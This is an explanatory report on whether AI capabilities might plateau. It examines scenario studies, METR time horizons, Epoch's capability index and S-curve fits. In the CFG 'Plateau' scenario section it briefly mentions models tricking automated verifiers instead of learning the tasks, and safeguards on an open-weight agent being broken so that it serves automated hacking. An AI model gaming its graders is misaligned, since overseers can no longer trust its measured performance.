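# Plateau scenarios for AI progress: whether capabilities level off, and what follows if today's become cheap and open

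## What is a plateau scenario?

A plateau scenario describes a future in which the best AI systems stop getting much better while their existing abilities keep spreading, through cheaper services and through models that anyone can download and run at home. Government foresight teams and think tanks usually write such scenarios alongside others in which progress continues or speeds up. The most capable systems at a given date are commonly called "the frontier", and a plateau, or stall, is a lasting period in which the frontier gains little or no new capability.

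That would be a break with the recent past. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), put growth in the computing power behind frontier models at more than fourfold a year since 2010, and test scores have climbed along with it. Whether this goes on is a live dispute, and a muddled one, because someone who claims that AI is levelling off may have any of four things in mind:

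1. Capability stops rising. The best system of 2030 can do about what the best system can do now. This is a plateau.
2. Capability goes on rising, at a clearly lower rate than before. This is a slowdown.
3. The tests stop registering gains, whatever the systems can do.
4. Firms and households make little use of what the systems can do, or earn little from it.

Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI progress to the history of passenger aircraft, and a slowdown to the history of antibiotic discovery. Passenger aircraft speeds rose fast from 1930 to 1960 and then plateaued at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. Antibiotic discovery had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, but new drugs came more slowly once chemists had found the easy ones.

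Test scores can level off while the systems keep improving, because a score near 100% leaves no room to show that the next model is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated once the three most capable reference models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability only from the questions that at least one of the three gets wrong.

Two measures of the same model can give very different results, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. On LMArena, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, users did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o. But on questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, it scored 99.6% against GPT-4o's 42%. Hobbs and colleagues, who report both results, suggest they differ partly because many users never ask for competition mathematics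 and some disliked GPT-5's cooler tone. Someone who followed only LMArena would have seen a plateau. AIME scores would also level off after GPT-5, because a model at 99.6% has almost no room to improve on that test.

Slow uptake is different from a plateau in capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, cites Eurostat data from early 2024 in which 13.5% of EU enterprises were using AI. That figure does not directly measure what the best model can do. However, disappointing productivity gains could put investors off, and with less investment, progress at the frontier might slow or stall. Rising revenue does not prove that the frontier is still advancing either, because adoption can grow for years using capabilities that already exist.

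### Training, weights and access

An AI model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. To train the model, the developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights step by step so that it gets better at some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Since about 2024, developers have put growing effort into a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for reasoning that leads to correct ones.

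Inference is the use of the finished model. It also needs computing power ("compute"), and more of it when the model works through a problem step by step before answering. So a developer can sometimes get better answers without changing the weights, by letting the model think for longer. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute, are a large part of why developers expect bigger training runs to produce better models. These laws describe patterns in past data, and no theory yet guarantees that they hold at larger scales or that lower prediction error will keep producing skills that people want.

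A trained model is in effect a file of weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it and alter it. The developer can't take it back. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and offers access through a service, so it can monitor users, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Distillation, which means training a smaller or later model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one way to make an expensive ability cheap.

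### Two yardsticks for the frontier

Recognising a plateau requires a measure that keeps working as models improve, and no single test does. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services adjusted for quality, reports that no available benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring rule) covers every model, and that benchmarks saturate and drop out of use within the study period. Two measures avoid this problem in different ways.

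METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, introduced the time horizon in 2025. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as the human time grows. In symbols, the chance that model $m$ completes task $i$ is

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\log h_m - \log t_i)\big)$$

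where $t_i$ is the human time, $\beta_m$ sets how sharply success drops off, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. The remaining term, $h_m$, is the model's time horizon. When a task takes a person exactly that long, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. A horizon at 80% success works the same way and comes out much shorter: in METR's 2025 evaluation, GPT-5's was 137 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. One misreading is common enough to mention. The horizon measures the human's time, and a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task of that length.

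Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. The index uses a similar equation, in which a model's expected score on benchmark $b$ is $\sigma\big(a_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$, where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ measures how well the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the scores, rather than using time to measure difficulty. A benchmark is rated as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. With enough overlap between tests, this method can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch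 fixes two values by hand. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

Both methods belong to item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the tradeoff between them. METR expresses ability in hours of work, a unit people understand. Epoch gives up that unit so that it can combine many benchmarks. A gain of five ECI points is a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but the index doesn't convert that gain into hours or money.

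Some outside evidence supports the order in which the ECI ranks models. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents with a different mix of benchmarks, ranks 74 models in an order that has a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. This is limited help in identifying a plateau, because a plateau is a claim about the size of the gaps between models, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

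### The OECD's "Progress Stalls"

Hobbs and colleagues describe four futures for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities, and their evidence ends in October 2025. In "Progress Stalls", existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop producing gains, compute and data might run short, or investors might pull out. A stall also requires that nobody finds a way around these obstacles, such as a new idea on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Public resistance or government policy could also stall progress without any technical limit.

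In this scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have broad knowledge and quickly complete clearly scoped tasks, including some that take a person hours. They still fabricate information, lose track during long tasks and barely learn from experience, so people have to supply the context and check the results. Companies keep building applications, and diffusion (the spread of existing abilities to more users, firms and countries) continues. Hobbs and colleagues say little more about the consequences because their subject is capability.

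They quantify the difference between a stall and a slowdown, starting from METR's estimates of time horizons for seven kinds of task. For the stall, they assumed that each horizon doubles from its current length and then stops growing. For the slowdown, they assumed that the horizons keep doubling, but that each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. In software, for example, the doubling time grows from seven months to about nine, then twelve, then fifteen. The table gives six of the seven horizons, all at a 50% success rate, with days counted as 24 hours.

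| Kind of task | Starting horizon | Mid-2030 if progress stalls | Mid-2030 if progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 12 hours | 1 day | over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 2 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Operating a computer | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
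| Driving without intervention | 1.6 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |

The last two columns show why a plateau should be distinguished from a slowdown, even though both would produce headlines about AI disappointing its investors. A system that can do a three-minute task on a computer is a curiosity, while one that can do a three-hour task is something like an assistant.

Hobbs and colleagues also argue against their own stall scenario, because past progress suggests that researchers will probably find some useful new algorithms by 2030, and scaling should bring some improvement even if the returns are disappointing. The experts they consulted mostly expected capabilities in line with the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, although some thought a stall plausible.

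### The UK's "Slow Burn"

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, contains five scenarios, and capability keeps rising in all of them. "Slow Burn" is the closest to a plateau. In it, progress continues until 2028 and then slows because compute runs short, current model designs reach their limits and good data for specialised work is scarce.

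By that point the systems can do far more than in the OECD's stall scenario. They write nearly all code, outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and match a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks. Skilled people are still better at open-ended work, original ideas and judgement calls. The systems are also poor at retaining skills they learn after release.

The consequences are mild overall. A market correction in 2028 puts many start-ups out of business and slows British growth for a while without causing a recession. Developers start competing on price, and open-weight models narrow the gap with closed ones. AI-assisted cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up. Organisations use AI widely but trust it with few tasks, so the economic gain is minimal and job losses fall mostly on junior, routine roles.

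In "Open Frontier", another scenario in the same set, systems in 2030 have almost exactly the same abilities as in "Slow Burn". The slowdown has a different cause, because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and with them access to compute. The systems are also more widely distributed. Open-weight models come close to the best closed ones, and many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Businesses adopt AI more deeply, productivity rises more, and more people lose their jobs. Attackers generally outpace defenders. On the office's five-point scale for security, where 5 is safest, "Slow Burn" scores 4 and "Open Frontier" scores 2. These scores are the scenario writers' judgements, not measurements. How dangerous or useful a slowdown is depends on who has the systems and how well others have prepared, as well as on how capable the best systems are.

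### CFG's "Plateau"

In "Plateau", one of five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, developers have used up the good text on the internet, synthetic data is costly and ineffective, and extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning helps only where someone has built a verifier, a program that automatically grades the model's attempts, and models learn to trick the verifiers instead of mastering the tasks. Agents lose track in long workflows. Adoption is incremental, the promised economic transformation doesn't arrive on time, and funding dries up.

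CFG presents this scenario as a story with dates. By late 2025, accountants and game developers rely on specialised agents, while general-purpose agents are still slow and easily distracted. By late 2026, progress at the frontier has largely stopped, but developers keep making models smaller. They distil the best ones into versions that run on phones and laptops without an internet connection, and some companies release older or smaller models openly. Communities adapt these to their own languages and needs. In early 2027, the leading company, a fictional "FrontierAI", bets on one last training run with five times the compute of any previous public model.

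The story then splits in two. In "A bright winter" the run brings modest gains and AI shares collapse. Life with AI is still fairly pleasant, because open models keep prices low, people have time to adapt, and large organisations defend themselves against a rise in cybercrime. In "Decentralised mayhem" an open-weight developer releases a powerful agent with safeguards against malicious retraining, and a research collective breaks them within months. Automated hacking overwhelms small firms and local governments. The US, the EU and China pass laws against publishing the weights of models above a certain training scale, but they can't recall the weights already in circulation.

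The darker ending of CFG's scenario begins when FrontierAI's gamble succeeds. The new system is reliable over much longer stretches of work, and the open-weight developer matches it four months later. The mayhem therefore follows from a new jump in frontier capabilities that spreads quickly, which is close to the opposite of a stall. The scenario illustrates well how fast an open release can outrun its safeguards, but it gives much less support to the claim that a true plateau ends in disorder.

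### What 2026 has already overtaken

Parts of these scenarios can already be tested. The OECD's stall scenario caps time horizons on software tasks at about four hours in 2030, a limit Hobbs and colleagues set by doubling GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. According to the Government Office for Science, the horizon measured by METR had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. The office adds a fair caution that METR's measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere, so the other caps in the table need separate tests.

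CFG's funding forecast has held up badly. It predicted that funding for very large data centres would become hard to find by early 2026. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science reported that capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that revenue at leading developers was multiplying from year to year. CFG's prediction of weak agents is also hard to reconcile with a 12-hour horizon, at least in software. The forecast that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026 has held up much better. "Slow Burn" can't be tested yet because its slowdown begins after 2028.

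This evidence rules out a plateau that began in 2025 at that year's level, at least for software, but it doesn't rule out a later one. Hobbs and colleagues themselves allow for rapid progress through 2027 and a plateau after that. A later plateau would also be at a higher level, leaving more powerful abilities to spread. Two questions therefore need separate evidence. The first is whether the frontier will stall, and if so when and at what level. The second is which of its abilities would then become cheap and open, how soon, and who would have them.

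## Can an S-curve be recognised before it flattens?

An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, bends at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Epidemics are the classic example, because a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. If AI capability follows such a curve, the bend will be hard to predict early, because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about the height of the ceiling.

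### The logistic function

The standard S-curve is the logistic function. For a time horizon $h$ that grows with time $t$, it reads

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{h_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

where $h_0$ is the starting horizon, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the early growth rate. As long as $h$ is small compared with $K$, the formula gives almost exactly $h_0 e^{rt}$, which is plain exponential growth. The inflection point comes when $h$ reaches half of $K$. After that, each month adds less than the month before.

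Suppose the best model has a horizon of 1 hour and the horizon doubles every four months. The table compares unlimited growth with two logistic curves that have the same start and early growth rate.

| Months | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 64 hours | Logistic, ceiling 640 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.2 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 58 hours |
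| 36 | 512 hours | 57 hours | 285 hours |

After a year the three curves are within about 10% of each other, although one will level off at 64 hours and another, the exponential, never will. After two years the 64-hour curve has just reached its inflection point and is at half the value of the exponential. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection by only about 13 months, because each doubling of the ceiling delays it by one doubling time.

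Real measurements are much too coarse to detect a 10% gap. In January METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. An interval with the same proportions around 8 hours would run from about 4 to 18 hours, so a reading of 7.2 hours couldn't distinguish the S-curve from the exponential. Even at the inflection point, one model's score couldn't separate them, because the interval around 32 hours would run from 17 to 73 and still include the exponential's 64.

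A trend across many models is steadier than any single estimate, because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error. But the remaining errors are largest for the newest models, where a bend would show. In March METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. Other reasonable ways of relating task length to success lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Noise in the estimates of how long people need for each task may also inflate the frontier models' horizons by a large but very uncertain amount. Correcting for these problems would mostly lower the newest models' horizons, which could remove an apparent acceleration or reveal a slowdown in a trend that had looked straight.

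One sign of an S-curve is a falling growth rate. On a logarithmic scale a logistic curve has no inflection point, because its growth rate, $r(1 - h/K)$, shrinks from the very beginning. In the example, the doubling time has already stretched from four months to eight when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. If the growth rate has fallen by 20%, the horizon is at a fifth of its ceiling and has little more than two doublings left. However, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days, which is wide enough that a fall of roughly 20% in the growth rate could go undetected.

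The shape of the curve also depends on how progress is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially in hours. But steady growth in hours needn't mean steady growth in ability, and one could flatten without the other.

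METR gives similar reasons for not forecasting a ceiling. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had only 12 frontier models to fit. A two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of their time horizons, and a curve with more parameters would probably overfit. METR says that unless the trend shows signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated page of results, adds that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

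### A fitted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic S-curve to the time horizons, by release date, of the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. They say this contradicts METR, which in their account had placed the inflection far in the future. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* claims only, in its appendix on alternative curves, that nobody can date the inflection.

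They also offer an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential for so long. In their account, gains from larger models and more data were running out by the time OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. Reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Their second model multiplies the two contributions:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

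Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the strength of the base model and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. Both $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for $b$ and 6 June 2026 for $r$. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

For comparison, Ge and colleagues also replaced the two logistic components with exponentials and with splines (flexible piecewise curves). They scored every version by its mean squared error on the horizons. They don't give the unit, but it must be squared minutes, since errors of that size in hours would be far larger than the horizons. The last column below is the square root of this error, roughly the size of a typical miss.

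| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, spline | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Much of the logistic's large lead over the exponential comes from how the fits are scored. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes on METR's older task suite, adds about 300 squared minutes to the error. Overestimating the original GPT-4 by a factor of two adds only about 29, because its horizon was 5.4 minutes. A curve fitted in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose in an almost straight line in 2025, from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 94 for OpenAI's o3 in April, 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July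 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, and the fit placed these models there.

METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, which penalises a factor-of-two miss equally for GPT-4 and the newest model. Early models therefore count fully, and a half-hour miss on the latest ones matters little. Which fit is better depends on how measurement errors scale with the horizon. METR says its errors are often a factor of two in either direction, so they are proportional to the horizon, which favours the logarithm.

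An odd result in the table illustrates the same point. A product of exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost perfectly if its reasoning term is negligible, yet its error is eight times as large. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on something else.

Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They say that comparing curves fitted to different targets isn't fair, that their own models have more parameters, and that they test every curve on the data they used to fit it. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning ability still needs validation and that progress has more than two ingredients. They call continued exponential improvement plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. In their abstract, they make the much stronger claim that the data do not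 support exponential growth.

### What the next models did

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. According to the log on METR's results page, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days later.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single logistic, but it can be estimated because a logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The models released around that point were o3, at 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes in July, so half the ceiling must be near 100 minutes. The ceiling is therefore very roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, well above that estimate.

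The two figures come from different versions of METR's task suite, and the newer version tends to give recent models longer horizons. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, far too little to explain the gap. The lower figure for Opus 4.6, from private tasks only, is still more than twice the ceiling. Opus 4.5's score of 289 minutes on the older suite, added in December, was an earlier hint that horizons had passed the ceiling, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes did not rule out a ceiling of 200.

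METR's long-run trend also gave too low a forecast. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have given about four hours in February. The product model tracked that trend until July, so Opus 4.6 was well above both.

None of this proves that the growth is exponential. Anyone can refit a logistic with Opus 4.6 included and get a higher ceiling and a later inflection, and the next model may overturn that fit too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, also reports in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

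### One S-curve after another

The idea of several technologies that each level off is worth keeping, whatever happened to the fit. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of $k$ logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Here $x$ is time, $\alpha$ is the spacing and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The proof rests on a simple fact. Well before its inflection point each factor behaves like an exponential, and well after it the factor is close to 1 and stops mattering. This gives three phases:

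- Up to time zero, all $k$ factors grow at once, and $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$.
- From the first inflection point to the last, $f$ is roughly $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(k - x/\alpha)^2\big)$. Its growth rate is then about $k - x/\alpha$, which drops by one each time another factor saturates.
- After the last inflection point, $f$ stays between 1/4 and 1.

The final plateau follows from the theorem's assumptions, because a product of finitely many factors with ceilings must itself have a ceiling. The middle phase is more informative. Growth there slows steadily on a logarithmic scale, well before the plateau, whereas growth in METR's data has sped up, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 against 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The theorem assumes that every technology contributes from the start. In the fitted model, reasoning contributes nothing until somebody trains an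 AI model to reason, which is much closer to how a series of S-curves could produce steady growth.

Suppose that each new technology multiplies the time horizon by 16, or four doublings, over 16 months and then adds nothing more. If each one starts just as the last runs out, the horizon doubles every four months for as long as new technologies keep coming, even though every one of them flattens. If each one arrives a year late, the horizon stays flat for a year at a time and the average doubling time rises to seven months. During such a pause, nobody can tell from the graph alone whether growth will resume.

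If progress depends on a few big ideas, it would take luck for new technologies to arrive in time to sustain it. When progress comes from hundreds of overlapping improvements, the gaps mostly average out, and researchers can switch to more productive work when one line stops yielding results. But overlap doesn't protect against a shortage of something every line of work needs, such as money or chips.

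The airspeed record is an example of a trend that levelled off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, attributes the rise in the record to three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and finally ramjets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record has stood since ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out that limit in advance, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next generation. The earlier speed records alone would not have revealed either fact.

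### Mistimed forecasts and the Lindy argument

Alexander wrote the essay against people who answer any rising AI graph by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another name for S-curves). He agrees that they do, but objects that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time of their forecast.

He gives three cases of failed forecasts. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates were about to ease, but the rates have kept falling. Annual energy outlooks kept predicting that additions of solar power would level off, but deployment kept growing at the same pace. His top example is the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues. He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. As he more or less admits, one could just as easily collect exponentials that people extrapolated too far.

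Alexander recommends Lindy's Law to anyone who has no idea what drives a trend. It is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old and implies about seven more. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%, but he doesn't show the calculation.

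It can be reconstructed as follows. Let $T$ be the total length of the trend and $t_0$ the time it has run so far. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction already over, $t_0/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the total exceeds some length $t$ is then

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t}$$

This is a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. With $t_0 = 7$, the chance that the trend lasts beyond nine years in total is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%. The median total duration is 14 years, which leaves seven more.

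That seven-year figure is a median, though, and Alexander also says "on average". With an index of 1, the average is infinite. For the average remaining time to be seven years, the index must be 2, and the chance of an end within two years becomes $1 - (7/9)^2$, or about 40%. The starting date matters at least as much. The table counts up to May 2026.

| When the trend began | Years so far | Ends within two years, index 1 | Ends within two years, index 2 |
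|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, start of the OECD's figures for training compute | 16 | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, an earlier date Alexander mentions | 9 | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, the date he uses | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 1.7 | 55% | 79% |

The last row follows Alexander's own version of the rule, which counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR estimates that growth has been faster since 2024 than over the whole period from 2019. If reasoning models began a new trend, the rule counts from their arrival.

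A trend "ends" if it speeds up, slows down or stops, but only a stop would be a plateau. Even if we accept his date and distribution, 22% is the chance of any break in the trend, so the chance of a plateau must be lower.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask whether a trend is about to end when it has become famous or when they have seen possible signs of trouble. Few people who study AI know as little as the rule assumes. Alexander says this too, and prefers forecasts based on a trend's causes when those causes are understood, as epidemiologists base theirs on the number of people still susceptible to infection. AI forecasters can count data centres and their costs, but they can't say how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data.

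He concludes that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some alarming level must either present such a model or accept Lindy's Law as the default. The same applies to people who extend the exponential. By his numbers, the present trend has a one in three chance of surviving until 2040.

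## Do current measurements show a slowdown?

Most charts of AI progress plot test scores, and a score with a maximum of 100% must eventually flatten. Suppose a model's ability grows by the same amount every year, and its chance of answering correctly follows the logistic curve that METR and Epoch both use. Its yearly benchmark scores might then be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The annual gain rises from 10 points to 38 and then falls back to 10, even though ability grows steadily. The scoring scale causes this slowdown, so a saturated benchmark is not evidence that ability has plateaued.

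By 2025, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, were approaching the maximum. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the leading models' scores rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% the following October. Over roughly the same months, the leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions by experts from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. GPQA scores would soon have levelled off, even though models were improving rapidly on the harder test.

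Joining the two lines doesn't help, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that AI testing in general has this problem, because each harder replacement test starts a new scale and breaks any long-term trend.

### The Epoch index

The ECI has no maximum score, but it still needs benchmarks that the best models can fail. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, that line has risen by 14 points a year. The equivalent line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose by 6 points a year.

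The newer line could still hide a recent slowdown, but the record rose at about the same pace in both parts of the period. It went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.5 in June 2025, or 14.6 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which set the June 2026 record, still held it when Epoch took its data on 1 September. OpenAI's o1 had held the record for longer, from December 2024 to the end of March 2025, and the trend continued afterwards.

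Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also tested whether progress sped up in 2024, by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A related Epoch AI analysis dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, after which it grew 90% faster, and the change in METR's time horizons to October 2024, after which they grew 40% faster. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

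Two measures that accelerate in the same year may not be independent evidence of faster progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both. Benchmark designers and model developers respond to each other, and both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning training helps most. The acceleration is probably real for those tasks, but it is much less clear how far it extends to other work.

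A measurement from November 2026 suggests that progress has accelerated further. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which has its own version of the ECI. METR's main result is that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on this index, including unreleased models, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up AI development). METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

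Epoch's public scores show something similar for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's best released models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Some of the faster gain was catching up, since Anthropic trailed OpenAI by three points in September 2025 and held the record nine months later. One company can therefore speed up sharply while the public frontier keeps its old pace. Outsiders can't check whether the unreleased models have raised the true frontier above that trend.

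### Straight lines and exponentials

The ECI's linear rise can be consistent with the exponential growth of METR's horizons. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's uses ability, and when that logarithm rises in a straight line, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. If each doubling of the horizon corresponded to the same number of ECI points, the two trends would describe the same growth in different units. At 14 points a year and one doubling every four months, each doubling would correspond to between four and five points.

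The conversion between ECI scores and time horizons is loose in practice. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but on METR's newer task suite Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-5 has one of about 210.

Nor does either scale have a claim to be the true one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Some conclusions survive a change of scale all the same. Let $C(t)$ be ability on one scale and $g$ a smooth, steadily rising function that converts it to another. The rate of progress on the new scale is

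$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(C(t)) = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

If $dC/dt$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever $g$ is, so a plateau on one scale is a plateau on all of them. A sudden halving of $dC/dt$ also appears as a sudden halving on every scale. But a suitable $g$ can remove a gradual slowdown or create one where there was none, so anyone who claims that progress is gradually slowing has to name the scale. This assumes that the two scales track the same underlying ability, and the tie between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 shows that they do so only roughly.

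### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's measurements show very fast growth in AI time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024. The same calculation on the older task suite gave 109 days, so changing the tasks alone changed the estimated growth rate by about a fifth.

Only 31 of the newer suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, which proved too few within weeks of the suite's introduction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite "now nearly saturated". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, it persuaded her that her January forecast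 of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was much too low.

A time horizon has no formal maximum, but METR can only measure it using some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Once the model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can no longer tell how far the model's ability extends. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that, as a result, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 16 hours on METR's graph in May.

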